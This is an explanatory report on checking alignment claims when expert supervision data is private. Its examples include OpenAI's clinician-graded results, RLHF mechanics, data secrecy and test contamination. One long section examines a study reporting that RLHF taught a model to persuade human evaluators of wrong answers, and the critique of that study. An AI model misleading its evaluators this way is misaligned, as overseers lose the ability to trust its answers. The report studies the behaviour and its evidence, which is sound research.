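# Reproducing alignment results when the expert supervision data cannot be shared

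## What does it mean to reproduce an alignment result?

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems behave as the people who build and use them intend. Much of the evidence in the field is human judgement. No formula can determine whether a chatbot has answered a suicidal user well or revealed too much about explosives, so developers ask experts such as psychiatrists, biologists, lawyers and security testers. These experts write sample answers, pick the better of two replies, or mark a reply as safe or unsafe. Their judgements are called expert supervision data when developers use them to train or grade a model. Developers often publish their conclusions but withhold the data, for reasons such as privacy, cost and security. Other researchers then have to work out how far they can check a finding without the evidence behind it.

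A typical finding comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Mental-health experts compared an updated GPT-5, at that time the default model in ChatGPT, with the older GPT-4o on difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. They found 52% fewer undesired answers from the new model, with "n=630" beside the figure. Suppose that a psychiatrist with no tie to the company wants to check this. The shopping list is long:

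- The prompts. OpenAI chose conversations likely to draw out bad answers, and warns that error rates on them do not match those in ordinary traffic.
- Both models' answers. The 52% is a relative drop. If GPT-4o gave undesired answers half the time, the new model still gives them 24% of the time; if GPT-4o failed one time in ten, the new rate is just under 5%. OpenAI published neither rate.
- The instructions to the raters. OpenAI has detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, to ideal and undesired behaviour, but leaves open whether the clinicians graded by them or by their own professional sense.
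- The individual labels, meaning who graded what and how. Clinicians agreed with one another on 71–77% of responses. If they call half of all answers undesired, two people guessing in those proportions would already agree 50% of the time. If they call only a fifth undesired, guessing gives 68%, and 71% looks poor.
- The exact model versions. "GPT-5" covers at least an August and an October model here.
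- The training data, to see what changed between the models and whether any test conversations slipped into training.
- The code that drew the answers from the models and turned labels into a percentage.

Readers also have to infer what n counts. The same post gives n=677 for psychosis, mania and similar conditions and n=507 for emotional reliance on the chatbot. With the earlier n=630, these add up to 1,814, and OpenAI says that clinicians reviewed "more than 1,800 model responses". So n probably counts individual responses, divided among the models. The 630 would then include about 315 responses from each of two models, or fewer from each if the clinicians graded more than two.

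A company can also withdraw a model version that a study depends on. When OpenAI announced in March 2023 that it would discontinue its code-writing model Codex, nearly a hundred papers had used it. Blankvoort (2026), in *The benefits of open-source AI*, describes this as a sudden loss of reproducibility for all of them. Any study that uses a closed model as its grader faces the same risk.

Outsiders seldom get anything close to the full list. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model developers and found that a reader could validate 21% of them using only the information provided. The main obstacles were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test and missing access to the test materials. In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule scored 412 claims from model cards (the fact sheets that accompany published models) and from reports of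 the benchmark project HELM, and rated 38.1% as well supported overall, but only 26.3% of the safety claims. Neither sample is large or random enough to give a rate for the whole industry, but both suggest that the typical published claim comes without the means to check it.

### Reproduction, replication and verification

This report follows the definitions in the US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019). Reproducibility means "obtaining consistent results using the same input data", along with the same code and conditions of analysis. Replicability means obtaining consistent results across studies that address the same question, each with its own data. The Academies also use the term generalisability for results that hold in contexts or populations unlike the original ones.

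Usage varies across fields. The National Academies found that some disciplines make no distinction between the terms, some draw it as above, and some reverse it, using "replication" when another team reuses the original author's materials. Computing followed the third usage for a while, and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the field's main professional society, adopted it in 2016 when it introduced badges for checked papers. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) swapped the terms on the advice of a standards body, so a "replicated" badge from before May 2020 corresponds to a "reproduced" badge from after it. In research on language technology, *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (2021) found a "bewildering range" of closely related terms, often with conflicting meanings.

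A reproduction of the self-harm finding would recount the grades on the 630 responses. Getting 52% again would confirm the arithmetic. But the recount would also give 52% if the grading instructions had favoured the new model's style, because it reuses the same labels, including any errors in them. A replication would recruit other clinicians, write new conversations and run both models again. Having new clinicians grade the old answers falls between the two. It also counts as replication, at least of the grading, because it produces new labels, which are the data used to calculate the percentage.

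A failed reproduction also means something different from a failed replication. In many cases, the National Academies expect a reproduction to match the original result almost exactly, so a mismatch points to an error or a missing detail. Replication succeeds or fails by degree, and a failure can have many causes, some of them harmless. For example, a second panel of clinicians might disagree with the first in good faith because they work in a country where crisis care is practiced differently.

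Reproducing an AI result with "the same data and code" can take more or less work, depending on which steps are repeated. Recounting stored labels takes minutes. Generating new answers requires access to the same model, and the answers will vary somewhat because models normally generate text partly at random. Retraining the model from its original data is the most demanding kind of reproduction, and the one outsiders most often lack the materials for.

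Third-party verification is a check by an outsider who sees non-public evidence and publishes a conclusion about it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines verification as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. It defines evaluation as measuring or analysing a system or the organisation behind it, and uses "assessment" to cover both. A university team that tests ChatGPT through its public website evaluates the product and may replicate a finding about it, but does not verify any claim about the 630 responses. A verifier who reads those responses under a confidentiality agreement and repeats the count has reproduced the result in private. The public then learns that a competent person checked the count and agreed with it, but has to trust that person's report.

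Developers accept this role for outsiders, at least in principle. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, writes that third-party assessments may, "in appropriate contexts", confirm safety claims, add methodological independence and supplement a developer's expertise. That qualifier leaves developers a good deal of discretion over which contexts count as appropriate.

### What the experts supply

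Experts can supervise a model in several ways. The simplest is to write demonstrations, which are answers the model should have given. Training on them makes the model more likely to produce similar answers. OpenAI's clinicians wrote ideal responses to mental-health prompts for its research. Strong models now write most demonstrations for general use, but Lambert notes in *Lecture 2* of a course on training language models that people are still needed for new kinds of task, such as those in healthcare and law.

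In a preference comparison, a rater sees two answers to one prompt and says which is better, often on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Lambert's textbook on the technique, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that these comparisons are popular because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Two details matter to anyone who later wants to check the work. The preferred answer may still be wrong, only less so than the other. Developers also commonly reduce the scale to "A" or "B" before training, so the training pairs no longer show how strongly the rater preferred one answer.

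A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer. Experts write it once, and people or models can grade any number of answers against it. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) describes a large example, HealthBench. Its 5,000 health conversations have physician-written criteria, and 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries helped build it. HealthBench is open, which shows that expert data does not have to be secret. Expert grades are the verdicts themselves, such as the "undesired" labels behind the 52%. Red-team findings come from people or systems that try to make a model misbehave. They consist of the prompts that worked, the transcripts, and the testers' conclusions about how serious the failure is.

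Developers can use any of these to train a model or to measure it. Outsiders can't confirm the reported number without the measurement data. If only the training data is private, they may still be able to check the number, but they can't rebuild the model or establish what caused the improvement. A hospital that only wants to know whether the October model handles crises better than GPT-4o would need the training set mainly to rule out that the model was trained on the test.

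In OpenAI's case the two uses are hard to separate. More than 170 clinicians supported the work by "one or more of" writing ideal responses, analysing answers, rating the safety of different models and giving general advice. OpenAI also used its taxonomies both to teach the model and to track its performance. If the clinicians who graded the model's answers also wrote the responses it was trained on, they would be judging answers similar to their own. OpenAI did not publish how far the two groups overlapped. Individual labels with anonymous rater numbers would show this.

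### From preferences to behaviour: RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known way to shape a model's behaviour with preference data. Lambert describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, largely on demonstrations. They then collect preference data and use it to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number for the answer's quality. Finally, the language model generates answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards high-scoring answers. No human reads the answers in this last step, so the training omits anything the reward model failed to learn from the raters.

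Most reward models rest on a formula that dates from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model. It gives every item a positive strength p and sets the chance that a judge prefers A to B at p(A)/(p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as exp(r), where r can be any number, turns this into:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r(A) - r(B))))

Here r(A) is the reward model's score for answer A. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A gap of 1 gives 0.73, a gap of 2 gives 0.88, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Training searches for scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. For each pair it minimises the loss

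-log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

If the chosen answer leads by 1, the loss is 0.31. If it trails by 1, the loss is 1.31 and the correction is larger.

Only the gaps between such a model's scores matter, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing, and an average reward of 4.2 on a private reward model is meaningless to an outsider. The gaps can also hide disagreement between experts. Suppose that psychiatrists prefer answer A nine times in ten, family doctors prefer B nine times in ten, and the dataset holds equal numbers of labels from each group. A reward model that has no information about who is judging fits these labels best by scoring A and B equally. Neither profession is indifferent between the two answers, but an outsider could discover this only from the individual labels.

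The last step needs a brake. A reward model is a proxy, and a language model that chases its score hard enough will find answers that score well and that people dislike. The training objective, as Lambert gives it, therefore subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

J = E[r(x, y)] - β × KL(π, π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y an answer to it, π the model in training and π_ref the model it started from. E[r(x, y)] is the average score of the answers π generates. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models' probabilities over answers differ, and it is zero when they are identical. The coefficient β sets the size of the penalty for this difference.

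The choice of β can greatly change the result. For the model that maximises this objective exactly, the odds of writing A rather than B equal the starting model's odds multiplied by exp((r(A) - r(B))/β). If two answers' scores differ by 1, the odds shift in favour of the better answer by a factor of about 7 when β is 0.5, and about 22,000 when β is 0.1. Real training stops short of the exact maximum, but the same labels and reward model can still produce anything from a slight change in behaviour to a near-total one. A full reproduction therefore needs β and the other settings, as well as the prompts, the starting model and the preference data. The preference data also has to suit the model, which learns less from raters' choices between another model's answers. Lambert found that, as of 2026, no openly available model came with its complete human preference data and the methods used to collect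 it.

Later methods keep the outline and change the reward. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a reward that multiplies two scores between 0 and 1, one for safety and one for helpfulness. A detailed answer that partly breaks the rules might score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety, which gives a reward of 0.45. A refusal that points the user to something useful might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, which gives a higher reward of 0.6. The model thus learns to help as far as the safety rules allow, and that limit depends on the two scoring models and the written policy they apply.

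### Three types of claim

Safe-completion training is also a good example of the claim that a method works, a causal claim that needs a comparison in which only the method differs. Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of one model, with the same architecture, pretraining data and other training steps, except that one learned to refuse dangerous requests and the other learned safe completion. They tested both on about 9,000 anonymised prompts from ChatGPT users, with four answers to each, and had both a reasoning model and human reviewers assess the answers. The safe-completion version did better on dual-use prompts, which could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and about equally well on clearly benign and clearly malicious ones. Outsiders cannot rerun the test because the prompts came from users' private conversations, but the paper describes the method and the grading criteria,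 so another laboratory could try the method on its own model. The claims below cannot be tested this way because they concern one company's product.

A claim that one model is safer than another does not identify the cause, and its meaning depends heavily on the comparison. The clinicians compared the October GPT-5 with GPT-4o, while OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares it with the August GPT-5 and uses language models as graders. Scores rose in 12 of 13 categories and fell slightly in the other, extremism. The largest increase was in mental health, from 0.273 to 0.926. That test set was new, and OpenAI had built it around cases in which its existing models did not yet give ideal answers. A test made from the old model's failures favours almost any successor, and without the prompts, outsiders cannot tell how much of the increase this explains. OpenAI has since made similar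 claims, reporting that safe-response performance on GPT-5.5 Instant had "improved by 52%" in cases of possible harm to others, which could mean a relative gain or a gain in percentage points.

A model resists misuse if people who try to break it mostly fail, so evidence of resistance is only as good as their attempts. For the same October update, OpenAI took prompts from its own safety tests and inserted known jailbreaks, which are wordings that get a model past its refusals. On requests about non-violent crime, the share of acceptable outputs rose from 92.6% to 95.7%. Those figures cover only attacks that OpenAI already knew. Red-teamers are needed to test how the model would fare against an inventive attacker, and their transcripts are the most dangerous data to publish.

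| Type of claim | Example | Private data behind it |
|---|---|---|
| A method works | Yuan and colleagues: safe-completion training beats refusal training on dual-use prompts | Training data and reward models; the two experimental models; about 9,000 user prompts; the answers and their grades |
| This model is safer | OpenAI: 52% fewer undesired answers on self-harm than GPT-4o | Test conversations; both models' answers; rater instructions; each clinician's labels |
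| This model resists misuse | OpenAI: fewer failures under known jailbreaks | Attack prompts; transcripts of successful attacks; the graders and their policies; red-team findings |

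## Why is expert supervision data kept private?

Developers were once more open with this kind of data. In 2022, Anthropic published about 160,000 comparisons in which paid crowdworkers had picked the more helpful or the more harmful of two answers. That year, OpenAI described the 40 contractors who had rated answers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and released the instructions it gave them. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) reviewed the public documents of six model programmes at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, up to GPT-5 and Claude 4, and found that Anthropic's 2022 dataset was the only preference data any of them had released.

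### What developers disclose

Chalkidis graded each programme on ten questions, such as who chose the model's objectives, how the company hired and trained its raters, and how many comparisons it collected. A grade of 0 meant no information, and a 4 meant an answer that met the standards of open science. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had ever given detailed answers, all in their early papers. Meta, for instance, reported about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 in 2023 but gave no figure for Llama 3 or Llama 4.

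Chalkidis doesn't rule out secrecy as an explanation for the decline but puts more weight on three others: newer reports concentrate on reasoning and other new abilities, companies may have little new to say about human feedback, and models now generate much of the data that people used to write. If a model wrote the labels, no rater's privacy needs protecting, and an outsider with the same model and instructions could produce similar labels cheaply.

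*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they make public. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41. Some of that fall may be because the researchers made several indicators stricter and added companies they had not scored before. Scores ranged from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM.

In *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary of its own project, Stanford CRFM reports that companies tend to do poorly on two groups of indicators, data acquisition and data properties. Several indicators in these groups bear directly on expert supervision: where a company gets new human-made data, what instructions it gives the people who produce it, how it pays them, whether any third party has direct access to the data, and whether an outsider could rebuild the data from its description.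 Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that xAI and Midjourney share no information about the data behind their models. The share of companies the researchers contacted that agreed to submit a report on themselves fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

IBM's score counts against the claim that the business makes secrecy unavoidable. Wan and colleagues conclude that scores mostly reflect how much each company cares about transparency. But IBM sells mainly to other businesses, and the four companies that do so earned about five times as many points as the rest for openness about data, computing power and other inputs. Corporate customers may ask more questions than people who use a free chatbot.

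### Commercial value and vendor contracts

Expert judgements are expensive. Lambert puts a smaller contract for preference data at about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks, and thinks developers probably spend millions of dollars on labels that never reach a final model. A rival who could download the finished data would avoid that expense. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature from a Chinese news site on people who train AI for a living, puts at billions of dollars the industry's spending on professionals who write grading criteria.

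Companies also have reason to worry about who owns their suppliers. In June 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, which sells human-labelled data to several competing developers. The same month, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (Metz, 2025) reported that OpenAI was ending its work with Scale. OpenAI had begun winding down that work months earlier, so Meta's stake can't be the only reason.

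Commercial value is a reason to keep data from competitors, but preference data should become less valuable over time. It is best suited to the model whose answers the raters compared, so comparisons between a 2023 model's answers would be much less useful to a rival building a model in 2026. Rating instructions and rubrics probably keep their value longer because they describe a good answer regardless of which model writes it. But they are also what a second team of clinicians would need most to repeat OpenAI's self-harm study.

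The argument is also much stronger for training data than for test results. Hundreds of thousands of comparisons can train a reward model, but the 630 responses behind OpenAI's 52% would make a very small training set, and the grades without the responses would be nearly useless for training.

Even a developer that wants to publish its data may be barred by contract. Lambert notes that the default terms of data contracts often prohibit buyers from openly releasing what they have bought, sometimes in the fine print. Buyers can negotiate these terms, and some companies do release data. NVIDIA, for example, has published large sets of human preferences. Big developers are in the best position to bargain because vendors have limited capacity and give priority to customers with large budgets or influential names. OpenAI and Google therefore have less excuse for accepting the standard terms than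 a university group with one small order. Depending on its wording, a ban on open release may still allow confidential inspection.

Vendors can also withhold details of a project from the raters. 凤凰网 follows a woman it calls Katya, who worked for Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to produce data for AI developers. On a project with several hundred other people, she wrote ideal answers to sample questions and detailed criteria for judging them. Nobody told her whose model she was training or what the project was for, and managers spoke only of "the client". Even if she were free to talk, someone in her position could not tell a researcher which published result used her work.

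Some developers may also keep supervision data private to hide that it might belong to other companies. Plaintiffs in a lawsuit allege that Mercor trained its clients' models on material that may belong to other companies, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors data handling*. Mercor strongly disputes the claims. A developer that had bought such material could hardly give this reason in public.

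### Leaks at the data vendors

The fear of exposure has some basis. *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files Through ‘Incredibly Janky’ Document* (Ticong, 2025) summarises an investigation by *Business Insider*, which found thousands of pages of Scale AI's project files in 85 Google documents. Anyone with the link could open the documents and edit some of them. The files included at least seven confidential manuals for work on Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. These manuals described the model's weaknesses and how contractors should address them. Another file held 700 prompts for improving the conversation of xAI's models. Scale AI responded by disabling public sharing and opening an investigation.

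Mercor was breached in spring 2026 through malicious code that hackers had planted in LiteLLM, a free tool that many companies use to connect their software to AI models. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reported that Mercor had confirmed it was among thousands of victims. A gang called Lapsus$ claimed to have taken as much as four terabytes of data. It was not confirmed whether this included customers' datasets, but The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reported that the breach may have exposed labelling protocols and the criteria developers use to select data. Meta suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely, while OpenAI investigated but kept its projects running.

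The commercial damage to Mercor seems to have been limited. Three months later, it was in talks to raise money at a $20 billion valuation, double its previous one (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*). Its customers still included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

Both cases support developers' claim that every additional copy of the data is a risk. They also make it harder to argue that the data is too sensitive for any outsider to see, since developers were already sharing confidential material with vendors, who shared it with large numbers of contractors. A developer could fairly reply that each contractor sees only a small part of a project, while an auditor might need all of it. That is a reason to have the auditor work on the developer's machines, so that no new copy leaves the developer's premises.

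### Privacy and dangerous content

Some records contain private information about people who never agreed to take part in research. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) shows from leaked documents that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to help improve OpenAI's models, and that the prompts can include sensitive personal information. Katya's second Mercor project involved grading real conversations, many apparently with users in Malaysia and Vietnam who were practising their English. Removing names only partly protects users. Someone who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts may also mention a diagnosis, an employer and a small town, and a relative could identify them from those details.

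Privacy is a strong reason not to publish the text of such conversations, and it weakens little with time. But OpenAI could still publish the grades in a table with one row for each response, showing which model wrote it, a random number for the rater and the grade. Anyone could then recompute the 52% and check how often clinicians disagreed, without seeing anything a user had typed. Privacy is also no reason to withhold conversations that a company's own staff or experts invented for the test.

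Raters need protection too. The Scale AI files listed contractors' personal email addresses beside labels such as "low quality" and "cheating", and the lawsuit over Mercor's breach concerns the data of more than 40,000 people, possibly including their Social Security numbers. Katya asked for a false name because she feared retaliation. But readers usually need to know only what kind of people did the rating, and early papers reported that. OpenAI disclosed that 53% of InstructGPT's raters lived in South-East Asia and 17% in the United States, while Anthropic reported that its raters were all based in the United States. On a small panel of specialists, even these details could identify someone. If only one psychiatrist on the panel comes from Iceland, a table that lists profession and country identifies that person. Broader categories, such as "Europe", would usually prevent this.

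Dangerous content can justify withholding material from the public indefinitely, because a working recipe for a weapon stays dangerous after the model that wrote it is retired. Not all red-teaming data is that dangerous, and Anthropic's 2022 release included conversations in which crowdworkers deliberately provoked harmful answers.

### Keeping test questions out of training data

A model that has seen the test during training can score well by recalling the answers, so its score is weak evidence of how it will handle new cases. Researchers call this contamination. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect by training dozens of small language models on ordinary text mixed with anywhere from zero to 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems. The models had 34 million to 344 million parameters (the adjustable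 numbers inside a model).

With up to 10 copies, the models scored about as well as clean ones. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, the contaminated models lost their whole advantage because they had memorised solutions and had not become better at mathematics.

One copy of the test is about 1.4 million tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and the largest model trained on roughly 6.9 billion tokens, so 100 copies made up about 2% of its training text. One copy on a website would not have as large an effect on the scores of models like these as 100 copies did. But even a single copy made almost all the models better at predicting the reference solutions than the researchers estimate they could have become with unlimited training on text without the test. Larger models also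 gained more from the same number of copies. For alignment tests, the bigger danger is probably that questions get into the later stages of training, which use much less data. Schaeffer and colleagues added copies only to the first stage, so their thresholds don't apply to the later ones.

A developer can also gain an advantage without any copies of the test by training on data that resembles it. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning mixture from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a separate test with prompts that resemble Arena's, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The extra data helped little on other tasks.

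Some companies had far more of this data than others. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. A company that runs its model on its own servers sees every question that Arena sends there. An independent test therefore has to be kept private from the developer above all, because hiding it from the public achieves little if the developer can collect the questions as they arrive.

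The contamination argument is weaker for a developer's own tests. OpenAI chose and holds the conversations in its self-harm test, and it also trains the models. Keeping the conversations off the web reduces the chance that they end up in someone's training data by accident, but the company best placed to train on them already has them. Outsiders would therefore want to know how much the test and the training data overlapped. Wan and colleagues found that none of the 13 companies adequately disclosed this overlap for their capability tests.

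Once a developer stops using a test, this reason for secrecy ends and the developer can publish the questions. Until then, it could release a sample, say 60 of several hundred prompts, and leave those out of future scoring. Readers could then at least judge whether the questions were sensible.

### Does secrecy also protect weak results?

A company with something to hide could give all the same reasons. Private testing can make a product look better than it is, and the best-documented example is Chatbot Arena. Singh and colleagues found that Arena let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions there in the run-up to Llama 4's release.

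To see how much this could matter, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model under different names. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap is not unusual. But a company that can choose which score to publish can rank higher by picking a lucky one. If the margins are 95% ranges, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 20 points above the model's true level. Real versions also differ in quality, so part of the gain from choosing the best would be genuine. Singh and colleagues could not see Meta's private scores and do not know how much it gained. Several of them work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, although anyone can repeat the 27-copy calculation.

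An outsider given all the votes for the published version would find nothing wrong with them, because the problem lies in the tests the company never reported. The same could happen with a safety claim if a developer ran five expert studies and published only the most flattering one. No public evidence shows that OpenAI did this with its 52%, but readers cannot rule it out.

Weak results can also go unnoticed by accident. While preparing their experiment, Schaeffer and colleagues found that a widely used free program for grading mathematics gave the test's own reference solutions a score of about 70% instead of 100%. They could find the fault because the program and the solutions were public, and they worked with the program's developers to fix it. If a company had made the same mistake in a private grader, only its own staff could have noticed.

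Developers can reasonably answer part of this objection. Trying several candidates and releasing the best is a normal way to build a product, and a company that had to publish every trial would reveal its plans to competitors. Singh and colleagues accept some reasons for private testing as valid, including anonymity before a release. Developers can also point to outside assessors, whose role they accept in principle. Routine outside assessment would answer much of the objection, but Wan and colleagues found that only some companies let third parties assess their models before release.

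The reply does not address how many tests a company ran. Singh and colleagues want Arena to cap private versions, at perhaps three per company at a time, and to publish every score permanently. A developer could similarly state how many expert studies it conducted before the one it reports, without revealing any prompts. The usual reasons for secrecy also don't apply to the separate error rates of GPT-4o and GPT-5 on the self-harm test. These two percentages contain no user's words and no instructions for an attacker, and they would be of little use to a competitor. The most likely drawback of publishing them is embarrassment if the new model's rate is high.

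## What can go unnoticed when outsiders cannot see the data?

Errors in private evaluations seldom become public, so the best evidence of what outsiders might miss comes from research with open materials. In one case, researchers made a claim about RLHF and put their code and a trained model online. Outsiders still took more than a year to publish the problems they found in those materials.

### A paper with public code

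In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF teaches a model to persuade people that its wrong answers are right. Their main test used QuALITY, which has reading-comprehension questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens. A small language model, Llama 2, picked one of two answers and wrote an argument for it, and a reward model scored the result. Then 35 people were shown the passage, the question and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct.

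RLHF barely changed the model's accuracy, but people believed it more often. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted the wrong answer 41.0% of the time before training and 65.1% afterwards. With a more general reward model, trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, the rate rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. In a programming test with ten students as evaluators, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. Earlier studies had prompted or trained models to deceive, but Wen and colleagues wrote that they had used "a standard RLHF pipeline", which would make the result a warning about ordinary practice.

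Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) tried to build on this work and described the attempt in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a blog post for the machine-learning conference ICLR. They ran the published code for the version with the general reward model and reproduced the training result, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell. But their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. They then tested the model that Wen and colleagues had released from the stage before RLHF, and it answered B in 88.5% of cases. Wen and colleagues had not known this.

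The odd pattern led the critics to check the code, which cut each story off after 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average passage, before showing it to the model. To find out how much this mattered, they gave GPT-4o the full and shortened stories and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough to answer the question. GPT-4o judged that it did not in about 86–88% of cases. GPT-4o can misjudge this too, but with the full story it chose the right answer more than 90% of the time.

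The reward model received even less information, with only the question, the two answers and the argument, and no part of the story. It could not distinguish real quotations from invented ones, so it could reward little except how convincing an argument sounded. Llama 2 rarely had enough text to work out the right answer, and giving that answer brought little extra reward.

Chandna and colleagues then ran the training again with the full story for both models. Llama 2 can take in only 4,096 tokens, so they switched to Llama 3.1. They also had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF. In the original run, it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%, the rate expected from guessing between two answers.

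### How far the criticism reaches

Wen and colleagues stand by their claim. They replied that they had deliberately kept the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text, and that judges in earlier research had not seen the full story either. They also pointed out that popular training software often shortens texts and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid this. They had never prompted the model to deceive anyone or explicitly rewarded it for doing so.

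The comparison with earlier judges is weak because those judges had other help, such as a tool that marked which quotations really came from the story. Wen and colleagues' own evaluators at least had three minutes with the passage. But even if every choice was deliberate, the paper never explained that the code cut the stories or that the reward model did not see them. Anyone who read "standard" in the ordinary sense would have assumed that the model could read the story.

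Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. The finding that these models misled these evaluators therefore still holds, but it is now in doubt whether ordinary RLHF would produce such models. The programming result is less open to this doubt because its reward came from running each program on two simple tests, and the code cut off only about a third of the problem descriptions.

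One of the critics' experiments also counts against their claim that the effect was "entirely due" to the missing text. They kept Llama 3.1 and the new prompts but brought back the shortened stories and the reward model without a story. Accuracy stayed near chance, as they expected. But the original pattern, in which the reward rises while accuracy falls, had already disappeared, so the new model or the new prompts must have been enough to remove it. Their evidence supports only the narrower claims that the original result does not hold after modest changes to the set-up, and that a model that can read the story learns to answer much better. Separating the causes would have taken more runs, each occupying eight high-end processors for about three days.

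The critics accept that training on human feedback can give a model incentives to mislead, and say this has happened in real products trained on users' reactions.

### What readers could have found without the code

Wen and colleagues left a few clues in their paper, but none that would have settled the matter.

| Problem | Clue in the paper | What outsiders needed |
|---|---|---|
| The code cuts stories to 482 tokens | The average passage is longer than Llama 2 can take in | Training code |
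| Most shortened stories lack the answer | None | Code, stories and questions |
| The reward model never sees the story | A list of training inputs leaves out the story, but also leaves it out for Llama 2, which did see part of it | Training code |
| The model nearly always picks the same letter | None | The released model, or its answers |

Wen and colleagues also trained another model with a reward based directly on the correct answers. Its accuracy improved, which they took as a sign that their RLHF code worked. But this check replaced the ordinary reward model, so it could not reveal what that reward model was missing.

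Publishing the human judgements alone would not have helped either. Anyone with every evaluator's verdicts and the correct answers could have recomputed the rise from 41.0% to 65.1% and got the same numbers. A table of OpenAI's clinician grades likewise could not reveal a fault in how OpenAI chose the conversations or ran the models.

The problem was not found quickly, even though the work was open. Wen and colleagues published in September 2024, and the critique appeared on the forum LessWrong 15 months later, in December 2025. Someone first had to run the code, notice a strange result and care enough to trace it.

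### OpenAI's clinician-graded evaluation

Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's October 2025 results on sensitive conversations for faults of this kind. The more than 170 clinicians who contributed came from a pool of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists. OpenAI does not say how many psychiatrists and psychologists graded the answers. The graders agreed 71–77% of the time, which OpenAI describes as "fair" reliability.

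The announcement opens with the 170 experts and a 65–80% reduction in responses that fall short of OpenAI's standards. That reduction is OpenAI's own estimate from ChatGPT traffic, with the August version of GPT-5 as the baseline, but a hurried reader could easily conclude that the experts measured it. The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o and found reductions of 39–52%. OpenAI also ran automated tests against the August model and reports the results as the share of answers that comply with its rules, so the last column below restates them in terms of failures. For psychosis and mania, for example, compliance rose from 27% to 92%, so failures fell from 73% to 8%.

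| Topic | Clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | ChatGPT traffic, compared with August GPT-5 | Automated test, compared with August GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar conditions | 39% fewer | 65% fewer | 89% fewer |
| Self-harm and suicide | 52% fewer | 65% fewer | 61% fewer |
| Emotional reliance | 42% fewer | About 80% fewer | 94% fewer |

The clinicians found the largest improvement on self-harm, where the automated test shows the smallest. The difference may be harmless, since GPT-4o and the August GPT-5 may have had different weaknesses and the two tests may have used different conversations. But an automated grader that was too lenient about delusions would produce the same pattern. To find out, researchers would need the clinicians and the grader to score the same answers, and OpenAI reports no such comparison.

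The traffic estimate depends on software that finds rare conversations among ordinary ones. OpenAI estimates that one in 10,000 messages (0.01%) shows possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose a detector catches all of these and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the rest. Among 10,000 messages, it would flag about 11, and about ten of those would be false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges that it must tolerate some false positives but gives no error rates for its detector. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many of the conversations behind the 65% involved anyone in distress.

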